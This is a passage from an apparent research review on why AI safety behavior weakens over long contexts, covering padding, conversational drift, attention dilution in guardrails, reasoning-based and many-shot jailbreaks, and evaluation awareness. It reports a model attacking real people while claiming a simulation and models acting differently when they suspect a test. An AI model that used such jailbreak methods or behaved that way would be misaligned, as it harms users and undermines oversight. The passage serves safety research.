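Length alone can't account for the losses, because the kind of padding also mattered. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task. Simple dilution predicts no such difference, because the task makes up the same share of the context in either order. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that models handle very distant tokens badly because such distances are uncommon in training, which would make unfamiliar positions the cause. But a general tendency of attention to favor recent tokens would produce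 the same result.

The conclusion also depends on the longest context tested. Grok 4 Fast changed abruptly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so a test that ended at 50,000 would have missed the worst behavior. In a further test at 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano was even less competent than at 200,000 but refused less often. Its refusals had risen by 200,000 tokens, so a researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that long contexts make this model more cautious.

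### Incompetence that looks like safety

At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks was a third of what it had been without padding. Taken alone, that looks like a large gain in safety, but the other two scores explain nearly all of it. The share of harmful tasks that the model didn't refuse fell from about 95 to about 60 percent, while its score on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying the two effects gives

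(0.60 / 0.95) × (40 / 80) ≈ 0.32,

or just under a third of the original harm score. This is a rough estimate. It assumes that competence fell equally on both kinds of task and that refusals played no part in the harmless score. Even so, lost competence seems to have contributed more to the apparent gain than the extra refusals did.

The extra refusals also shouldn't count as caution without further evidence. A model that had become more careful would refuse more harmful tasks and keep doing the harmless ones, while a confused model might refuse both, perhaps because it can no longer find the request. Hadeliya and colleagues note that Grok 4 Fast may refuse even harmless tasks. Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless tasks separately at every context length would show how much of any rise comes from confusion.

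Some agents refused only after calling a tool, for example to run a search. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They count the same as refusals at the start in a plain refusal rate, even though the agent may already have gathered information or taken a harmful action.

Gibberish is hard to score with only two labels. Hadeliya and colleagues compare Grok 4 Fast's behavior beyond 50,000 tokens to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. They used a second language model to judge whether each transcript contained a refusal, yes or no. Such a judge would probably record a garbled transcript as a failure to refuse, so some of Grok 4 Fast's apparent loss of caution may be a loss of coherence. Guardrails raise the same problem, because a script that expects "safe" or "unsafe" must also handle answers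 that are neither. Adding a third label for unreadable output and reporting its frequency at each length would address this.

Judges can also misclassify clear answers. GPT-4.1-nano judged its own refusals and those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast, but it missed cases in which GPT-5 declined by offering a harmless alternative, so the researchers used GPT-4o with a stricter prompt for GPT-5. GPT-5's refusal rate is therefore not strictly comparable with the others. Any judge could also distort the measured relationship between refusal rate and context length if a model's way of declining changed as the context grew.

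### Does drift settle?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions levels off over a long conversation, rather than growing steadily as small errors pile up. They also argue that reminders can lower the level at which drift settles.

At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a tested model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. If *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, their model of drift is

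*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ.

Here *g* is the systematic change in the divergence, *η* is random noise and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, the divergence fluctuates around a stable level, *D*\*. Under steady decay, *g* would be positive at every level and the divergence would keep rising.

Dongre and colleagues looked for this pattern in two settings. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone and within a word limit, while new instructions over eight turns pushed it to be chattier and add personal anecdotes. In the second, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. In both settings, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the customers' average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, depending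 on the model. It also raised the scores an AI judge gave them from just under 3 to about 3.4 out of 5.

To check for a pull toward a stable level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* *D*ₜ.

If *b* is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and *D*\* is −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so *D*\* was 20.4. With reminders, it fell to 17.6. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, *D*\* rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent.

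The negative slopes are weaker evidence than they appear. If the divergence at each turn were a random number unrelated to the last, a very high value would usually precede a lower one, because most values are lower, and the fitted *b* would be near −1. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.95 and −1.25, which looks more like noise around an average than a force that brings a straying model back. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, −2.44, doesn't fit the theory, because it implies that each departure from *D*\* switches direction and grows by 44 percent per turn instead of shrinking. This value is probably a fluke, since an eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes to fit.

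The data count against rapid, steady growth, but slow growth could easily go undetected. For Llama 3.1 70B, the noise had a standard deviation of about 4.3. A rise of 0.5 per turn would add 3.5 over eight turns, which would be hard to notice, but over 100 turns it would add about 50 to a starting level of about 15.

A stable divergence wouldn't guarantee stable safety behavior either. Dongre and colleagues didn't measure safety behavior, and they distinguish losing relevant context from departing from intended values. The divergence is already substantial in the early turns, so much of it may reflect ordinary differences in style between GPT-4.1 and smaller models. Even if the chance of a violation on each turn stays constant, a longer conversation is more likely to contain one.

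### Fifteen turns about code, fifteen about grief

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that conversations on different subjects drift by different amounts by the same turn, which suggests that length itself doesn't cause the drift.

They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the activity when the model answered as its usual self. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how far the model is acting as its default assistant rather than some other character.

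Other AI models simulated the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. In coding and writing help, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well outside that range. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

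Lu and colleagues also found that the meaning of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

That is evidence against gradual erosion but doesn't rule it out. A user on turn 15 is responding to 14 earlier replies, so the message reflects some of the conversation's history. A cleaner test would send the fifteenth message of a therapy conversation as the first message of a new one, or after 14 turns of coding help. If the model responded the same way each time, its response would depend on the message rather than on the turns before it.

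In one of their case studies, safety improved as the conversation continued. A user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the model gave unethical advice. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back toward the assistant's range. The model had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but when the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

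Drift can also matter within a couple of turns. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though both are about equally far from the assistant persona.

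The researchers reduced the harm without shortening the conversation by setting a floor on the model's position along the axis, so that its internal activity couldn't move too far from the assistant's usual range. This cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. They also replayed conversations in which models had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, using the same user messages. With the floor in place, the models gave safer answers, so a safe answer was still possible after that many turns. But the floor also improved the models' earlier replies, which left them fewer bad examples of their own to continue.

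Fifteen turns probably amount to several thousand tokens, far fewer than the 50,000 to 100,000 at which Grok 4 Fast broke down under padding, so the two failures probably have at least partly different causes. The models Lu and colleagues tested were well behind the frontier and did not reason before answering, so newer systems may drift less or differently.

### What developers report about long conversations

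In an August 2025 statement about ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the training's influence on the replies must be weakening. The statement doesn't quantify this weakening or separate the effect of the number of messages from that of the topic. Its example was a user with suicidal thoughts, and the topic may matter there, because emotional disclosure was one of the things that moved models away from the assistant persona in Lu and colleagues' much shorter conversations.

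OpenAI has since reported that an October update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI also said the updated model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That is reassuring about the level of safety, but one score for long conversations can't show whether safety falls as they get longer. Testing that would require placing the same disclosure or request after, say, 2, 20 and 200 messages of comparable content.

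Anthropic has published similar scores for multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent, compared with 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tests whether models can correct course when they continue real conversations that have already become worrying. This comes closer to testing how a bad history affects a model, although recovering from such a history can be harder than avoiding creating one.

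In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic compares each model with its predecessors. It found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns. It also reports that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did, which could matter when a user reveals a harmful plan in stages. Anthropic saw some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems by updating the system prompt, the instructions at the start of every conversation on claude.ai. This suggests that the models could respond well if told how. But a model might lose track of those instructions as a conversation grows, so this kind of fix particularly needs testing in long conversations.

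OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with multi-turn jailbreaks and with simulated users in mental distress. The largest independent effort to test how models respond to users in distress comes from Transluce, a research organization that in August 2026 announced results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The conversations contained just over a million messages in all, or about 20 each. OpenAI's warning about "many messages over a long period of time" probably refers to considerably longer conversations.

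### When a model suspects a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. Anthropic scored transcripts of its behavioral audits for internal evidence that the model thought it was in a test and that this thought influenced a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes behavior, or in which direction.

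A model's suspicion that it is being tested may change with context length, which could distort a curve of safety behavior against length. A harmful request followed by 200,000 random tokens looks artificial and might make a model behave more safely. A long, ordinary conversation could have the opposite effect because it looks less like a test than a single blunt request does. The model would seem to grow safer with length in the first case and less safe in the second, even if length had no effect of its own. Researchers could check for this by measuring suspicion at every length and comparing runs in which it is about equal.

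However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't excuse bad behavior. During a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, misbehavior late in a long test is real evidence of erosion even if the model suspects a test, but good behavior at every length is less reassuring if the model was suspicious throughout.

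Suspicious runs are hard to filter out. Researchers usually identify them by reading the model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. A model can also act on a suspicion it never writes down, so researchers who rely on the written reasoning will leave some of the affected runs in the length curve.

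## Testing for a shared cause: attention spread over more tokens

A length curve can show that safe behavior declines but not why. Dilution is one of the two explanations for the decline that could also account for failures on long sums. Researchers have looked for it in small algorithmic networks and in safety systems.

### How extra tokens take weight from a relevant one

A transformer contains many attention heads, units that each compute their own set of attention weights. Each score measures how well a query, a list of numbers computed from the current token, matches a key, a similar list computed from a token the head can see. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. If the relevant token has a score of *s*\* and the others have scores *s*ⱼ, the weight on the relevant token is

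*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)).

Exponentials are always positive, so every added token enlarges the denominator and reduces *a*\*, provided the existing scores stay the same. To see how quickly, suppose that the relevant token scores *g* higher than each of the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*s*\*) gives, for a context of *n* tokens,

*a*\* = 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1) exp(−*g*)).

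When *n* is much larger than exp(*g*), this is close to exp(*g*)/*n*, so doubling the context halves the weight. If the gap cannot exceed *g*, the weight cannot exceed this value and must approach zero as the context grows.

If the relevant token's attention score before the softmax is 10 higher than each other token's, it gets exp(10), or about 22,000, times as much weight as any one of them. About 22,000 other tokens together therefore get as much weight as the relevant token.

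| Tokens in context | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed to keep a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

The last column grows with the logarithm of the context length. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this growth is needed to guarantee a fixed weight in the worst case, when every other token scores as high as the gap allows.

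The relevant token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as their number. One other token with the same score reduces that weight as much as 22,000 tokens that each score 10 lower.

### A limit that every softmax head reaches

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that attention must disperse under certain assumptions. For any threshold, however small, there is a context length at which every token's weight is below it. The proof assumes that the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, the network's layers are continuous functions, each head attends to the whole context, and the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, is above zero.

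The proof shows that scores can't grow without limit. A finite vocabulary confines the input vectors to a bounded region. Continuous layers map that region to another bounded region, and attention only averages vectors, so its outputs stay bounded too. Queries, keys and scores therefore stay within fixed bounds at every length. If δ is the largest possible difference between two scores and θ is the temperature, every weight lies between exp(−δ/θ)/*n* and exp(δ/θ)/*n*.

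Dispersion eventually causes errors. Suppose a network with one attention head must report the highest value in a list of one high value and many copies of a lower one. At some length, the attention weight on the high value becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, and the network reports the lower value instead. A network could miss one harmful sentence in a very long harmless document for the same reason.

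Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items and report its class. Accuracy was 98.6 percent at 16 items, 89.7 percent at 128 and 53.8 percent at 1,024. At 16,384 items it was 12.4 percent, barely better than guessing among the ten classes.

This is compatible with the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which transformers that learn to check whether "ab" appears anywhere can also do so on longer inputs. Their guarantee covers lengths only up to the model's full context length, while the dispersion theorem concerns lengths without limit.

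Dispersion matters in practice only if it sets in before the context window ends, and the length at which it sets in varies enormously between heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 7B, an open Google model, a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores averaged 5.8 across heads. A head with that spread can give no token more than about 8 percent of the weight at that length. The widest spread was 32.7, which would in principle let one token keep nearly all the weight among a billion, so although the theorem also applies to that head, it guarantees dispersion only at lengths nobody will ever use.

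Lowering the temperature sharpens attention, so Veličković and colleagues lowered it automatically whenever a head's weights were widely spread. In the one-head network, this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. When they built this adjustment into Gemma 2B and fine-tuned the model on 30 algorithmic tasks, it helped on nearly all of them.

### Attention with exact zeros

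Softmax always gives an irrelevant token some weight. Sparse attention can give it none. In one simple version, the weight on a token with score *s* is

max(0, *s* − τ),

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a million more tokens that score 0 leaves all three weights unchanged.

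Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained small transformers with a gentler version of this rule that also adjusts the scores as the context grows. One task was to return the values paired with given keys. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, the sparse model was 95.3 percent accurate at about 65,000 tokens, and the softmax model was 3.0 percent accurate. They also trained 420-million-parameter language models on texts of 2,048 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the sparse model found a hidden passkey 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for the softmax model.

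Those differences are large, but dispersion evidently explains only part of the problem. The softmax model was still 97.8 percent accurate on the paired-values task at 64 times its training length, so attention became a bottleneck only well beyond the training length. On sorting, every method scored zero at eight times the training length. Sparse attention can also discard too much. On the paired-values task, accuracy fell to 6.2 percent at only four times the training length under a rule that always kept the 32 highest-scoring tokens, and to 9.3 percent at the longest length tested under sparse attention without the adjustment for length.

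Like dropout, sparse attention could be used in a safety test, and it has the advantage of changing the suspected cause directly. Vasylenko and colleagues did not run such a test.

### One unsafe passage in 32,000 words

The closest study of dilution in a safety system is *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested guardrails. The researchers took safe and unsafe passages from 17 existing benchmarks and added Wikipedia text that several guardrails had judged harmless. The documents ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, the end or one of three points between.

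Chen and colleagues tested 13 guardrails, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, for a total of 15 configurations. The share of unsafe passages detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest documents to the longest. The losses ranged from 15 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to 86 for WildGuard, which detected almost nothing at the longest length. The share of safe documents judged correctly fell by only about 1 point on average, so most of the guardrails were becoming more likely to answer "safe" rather than becoming erratic, though a few did become erratic. At 32,768 words, nearly 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs were not a readable verdict, and the researchers counted these as errors.

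A second set of documents separates the effect of dilution from that of absolute length. These documents are just as long, but they consist entirely of the unsafe passage, repeated. Detection fell from 85 to 68 percent in these documents, compared with 76 to 25 percent in neutral filler. If the two effects simply add up, absolute length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost in filler and dilution for the other 33.

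That split probably overstates the effect of dilution. Repeating the passage keeps its share of the text constant, but it also ensures that a copy is close to where the guardrail produces its output. The 33 points could therefore include a loss from distance. Position clearly mattered in the filler experiment. For 256-word user prompts, detection was about 7 points better when the passage was at either end than when it was further in. At 16,384 words, the difference was 31 points, even though the passage's share of the text was the same in every position.

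Detection also fell with filler other than Wikipedia text. Across six guardrails, it fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage reduced detection slightly less than unrelated filler did, perhaps because it kept the guardrail sensitive to the risky subject.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly at spotting requests for cyberattacks in long ones. Using the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average kept a small harmful portion from being averaged out. But their softmax probe raised too many false alarms on long contexts. Most guardrails had the opposite problem, and diluting a harmful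 signal would not be expected to cause false alarms.

### From attention to score to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guardrails for a chain of three steps. The first is how much attention the unsafe passage receives from the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict. The second is the margin, the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The third is the verdict, which is "unsafe" when the margin is positive.

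In all six guardrails, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as documents grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The average margin also shrank, and for several guardrails many margins became negative. When the unsafe passage filled the whole document, attention to it rose with length and most margins held steady. Dilution of attention therefore fits the results for these six guardrails, but it doesn't explain the 18-point loss with repeated text.

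Documents grew 128-fold in this experiment, but attention fell only three- to fivefold, far less than the formula's worst case. The unsafe passage must have scored high enough relative to the other text to make up for much of the added length.

Attention, margins and detection all fall with length, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of length from both. Across 48 combinations of guardrail and length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection.

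These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The margin determines the verdict, so a high correlation between the two is almost guaranteed. The calculation also controls for length but not for which guardrail is used, and a guardrail that is better at every length could produce much of the correlation by itself. Chen and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a causal chain but doesn't establish one.

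The 5 percent of heads that attend most to the unsafe passage account for between 28 and 52 percent of all the attention it gets. Each guardrail is a fine-tuned version of a general-purpose model, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the base model already had these heads. Ranking all the heads by attention to the passage gave similar orders in the guardrail and its base, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. The top of the ranking was less similar. Of the heads in either top group, only 9 to 47 percent were in both. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing ability to look things up, and somewhat changed which heads contribute most, without creating a separate safety mechanism.

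### What happened when researchers intervened

Chen and colleagues changed attention in two ways, using documents of 8,192 words or more, because correlations can't show the effect of such changes.

First, they hid everything except the unsafe passage and the standard text around the input. Detection rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they showed an equal amount of filler instead of the passage, detection fell to 24.0 percent, so shortening the visible text helped only when the passage remained visible. These guardrails flagged about a quarter of the inputs even with the unsafe passage hidden, so some of their detections in the other conditions may not have been responses to the passage either. This is good causal evidence that filler reduces detection, but hiding text changes much more than the attention at the last token.

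The second, more precise intervention left the text alone and multiplied the attention that the top 5 percent of heads paid to the passage, at the last token only. Doubling this attention raised detection by 1.5 points, quadrupling it raised detection by 3.8, and an eightfold increase raised it by 6.4. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in the top heads therefore influences the verdict, but even the largest increase recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. The rest of the loss may arise in other heads or at earlier tokens, or it may have little to do with attention.

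Neither intervention would work in a real product, because both require knowing where the unsafe passage is. Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't require knowing this. In one, they lowered the temperature of the selected heads, much as Veličković and colleagues had done for algorithmic tasks. In the other, they split the document into chunks and flagged it if any chunk looked unsafe. Without a remedy, the average F1, which penalizes both missed unsafe text and false alarms, fell from 83 on the shortest documents to 40 on the longest. On the longest documents, the best temperature setting raised it to 56 and the best chunk size to 78.

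Chunking worked so well because the guardrails could still recognize unsafe text in small portions. It would be less useful against a harmful plan that a user reveals a little at a time, since each chunk might look harmless on its own.

### The case for a common mechanism

These results are the closest researchers have come to finding a mechanism shared by algorithmic and safety failures. The same formula limits attention heads that pick out the largest number and heads that detect an unsafe sentence, and lowering the temperature helps with both kinds of task. The heads that detect unsafe text are also partly inherited from general-purpose models.

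But neither group tested both kinds of task in one model. Sharper attention can help two networks even if the gain in one doesn't predict the gain in the other. A better test would sharpen the same heads in one model and check whether its gains on long lookups matched its gains on unsafe text.

A more basic objection is that guardrails classify text and don't act on values. A guardrail only has to detect unsafe text, but a chatbot that detects a harmful request must also decline it, and measuring its attention to the request can't show that it will. Dilution could still help explain why harmless filler sometimes weakens a chatbot's refusals, or why an agent overlooks a constraint from many turns earlier. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies the second problem, treats a growing context as a possible contributor to the risk, not an unconditional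 cause.

### Rivals do more damage than filler

If the amount of text alone were the problem, any filler should hurt performance. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this with five open models of up to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," and the model had to supply the code at the end. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral text, such as random words, or similar statements about other codes.

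With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96 percent accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements in the same positions, its accuracy was 11 to 21 percent at 8,000 tokens and above. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were at least 97 percent accurate without such a conflict and 25 to 52 percent accurate with at least one.

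The formula predicts this when neutral tokens score very low and a contradictory statement scores almost as high as the right one. In the same short contexts, attention to the correct statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half its attention to the statement with almost no harm, but beyond that it failed abruptly. Attention had little predictive value when there was no conflict. The evidence is also correlational, because Liu didn't manipulate attention.

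Neutral Wikipedia text most likely did so much damage to guardrails because their task gives the model a less specific target than Liu's does. Liu's question repeats the wording of the statement almost exactly, which should give the right tokens a very high attention score. A guardrail has to detect harm of any kind, in any wording, so the gap in scores between the unsafe passage and everything else is probably smaller. If so, a chatbot should be able to keep track of a specific, distinctively worded rule through a lot of unrelated text but have more trouble with a vague rule, or with one that later messages seem to contradict.

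### Is there a cost to length itself?

The loss with repeated unsafe text suggests that length can do harm without dilution. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

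They then hid the irrelevant tokens from attention and left the rest in their original positions. Hidden tokens can't take any attention, yet accuracy still dropped by at least 7.9 percent at 30,000 tokens. Liu reproduced the effect on multiple-choice questions but disputes what it means. In the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Hiding tokens creates a long gap in the positions, which a model never encounters in training, so the drop may come from that gap rather than from ordinary length.

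Du and colleagues partly address this by placing the information directly before the question, where accuracy also fell. But the filler was visible, so dilution could have caused the drop. Neither experiment removes both causes. Liu's own results are also compatible with length somewhat impairing reasoning, since 4,096 tokens of visible blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59 to 36 percent.

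The important finding for safety is that a model can recite information perfectly and still use it badly. Even if an agent repeats its instructions word for word late in a run, an evaluator can't conclude that it will follow them.

### Why dilution doesn't follow from the formula alone

The derivation at the start of this section assumed that adding tokens leaves every existing score the same, which isn't true of real models. Beyond the first layer, each token's internal state contains information from the text before it, so added text changes the query at the point where the model decides what to do. It can also change the keys of any tokens that come after it. As a result, attention to a rule could fall by more than the formula predicts, or it could rise. The dispersion theorem allows for such changes, but it guarantees a decline only when the context is long enough, which may be very long.

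There is evidence that attention scores do change. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that as a model's harmless reasoning grew longer, attention to the harmful part of its prompt fell relative to attention to the harmless part. Extra tokens in the softmax denominator alone would reduce both by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged, so something else, such as a different query or the greater distance, must have shifted the scores.

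Bansal and colleagues briefly trained a model on the long text it was given, changing only the weights that produce queries. For Qwen3-4B, this improved average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on selected tasks from two long-text benchmarks. The keys stayed the same, so the information was already available and the original queries had retrieved it poorly.

Letting the model write more reasoning before it answered was much less effective in long contexts. Bansal and colleagues proved that a newly written token can pass on the relevant information only to the extent that it attended to that information itself, which can explain this result. If no reasoning step attends to the instruction, adding more steps won't recover it.

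### Attention to instructions during long reasoning

Reasoning also adds tokens to the context, so a model that reasons at length could pay less attention to the request itself. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), Wu, Xiong and colleagues propose that this is why reasoning can make models easier to manipulate. They compared refusal rates with reasoning turned off and with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The refusal rate for plainly worded harmful requests stayed above 99 percent either way, but reasoning usually lowered the rate for requests disguised to get past safety training, in one case from 92 to 57 percent.

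That pattern already fits poorly with a simple dilution account. Long reasoning should reduce attention to plain requests as well as disguised ones, unless plain requests are so easy to recognize that the model still recognizes them with less attention.

Wu and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the original input fell as the reasoning grew. This is a correlation, because they never changed attention while keeping the text the same. They call attention dilution the root cause of the problem in their abstract, but a possible mechanism in their conclusion. The second description is closer to what they demonstrated.

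Wu and colleagues' one intervention was to insert the original input again after the reasoning. Refusals of disguised requests rose by 0.4 to 7.6 points in two Qwen3 models. As with restating a rule, that gain could have several explanations besides dilution. A fixed reminder to check whether the answer is safe raised refusals more on average, by about 6.6 points compared with 4.8. The reminder contained nothing from the original request, so it can't have worked by restoring the request's share of attention. It also told the model to refuse harmful requests, and Wu and colleagues didn't check whether it caused more refusals of harmless ones.

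Repeating the input did improve accuracy by about 3 points on math and logic problems with distracting text, while the safety reminder reduced it slightly. Long reasoning may therefore weaken the original question's influence on a model's answer. To test whether this also weakens refusals, researchers could use the method Chen and colleagues applied to guardrails. They would increase attention to the request in selected heads, without changing the context, and compare the result with the same increase in randomly chosen heads.

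## Testing for a different cause: learning from what the context shows

A long context can weaken safe behavior by diluting the relevant text, or by including examples of unsafe behavior that the model learns from. In many-shot jailbreaking, a model may continue a pattern of harmful answers even though it hasn't lost track of anything in the context.

A model must handle long inputs well to learn from hundreds of examples in its context, and a model that fails on long sums has trouble with long inputs. The models that pass the arithmetic test could therefore be the ones whose safe behavior erodes fastest, contrary to the simple prediction that length-generalization failures go with faster erosion.

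### A power law for bad examples

Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking experiments, most of them on Claude 2.0, measured how a model's answers change as the number of bad examples in its prompt grows. Five examples had no effect, while 256 consistently led the model to give harmful answers. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, from four developers, answer as someone with the trait would.

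The researchers also measured how probable a given harmful response was, which let them detect a change long before the model would actually produce the response. The average followed a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful response)] = *C* *n*^(−α) + *K*.

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the response. It is zero when the model is certain to give that response and grows as the response becomes less likely, so it can serve as a measure of resistance. *n* is the number of examples. The intercept, *C*, sets the initial resistance, and the slope, α, sets how quickly examples reduce it. *K* is a floor below which resistance never falls. If *K* is zero, halving the resistance takes about ten times as many examples when α is 0.3 and about three times as many when α is 0.6.

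The law describes the probability of particular responses, not the chance of getting any harmful answer. The difference hardly matters for a one-word answer, but for a long answer, some of the rise in probability may come from the model picking up the style of the examples.

Anthropic found power laws of the same form on six sets of harmless questions testing logic, trivia and common sense, where more examples made the right answer more likely. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning from harmful examples. Simplified mathematical models of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next, also produced power laws. But many different processes follow power laws, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

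A test with mismatched topics is more convincing. The researchers tried to get deceptive answers from the model using only examples about discrimination, and failed. A mix of examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. If length alone were enough to wear down refusals, the discrimination examples should have worked too. The model seems to have generalized from the examples, and it generalized further when they were more varied.

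Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of misbehaving. Anthropic also found that safety training raised the intercept but left the slope about the same.

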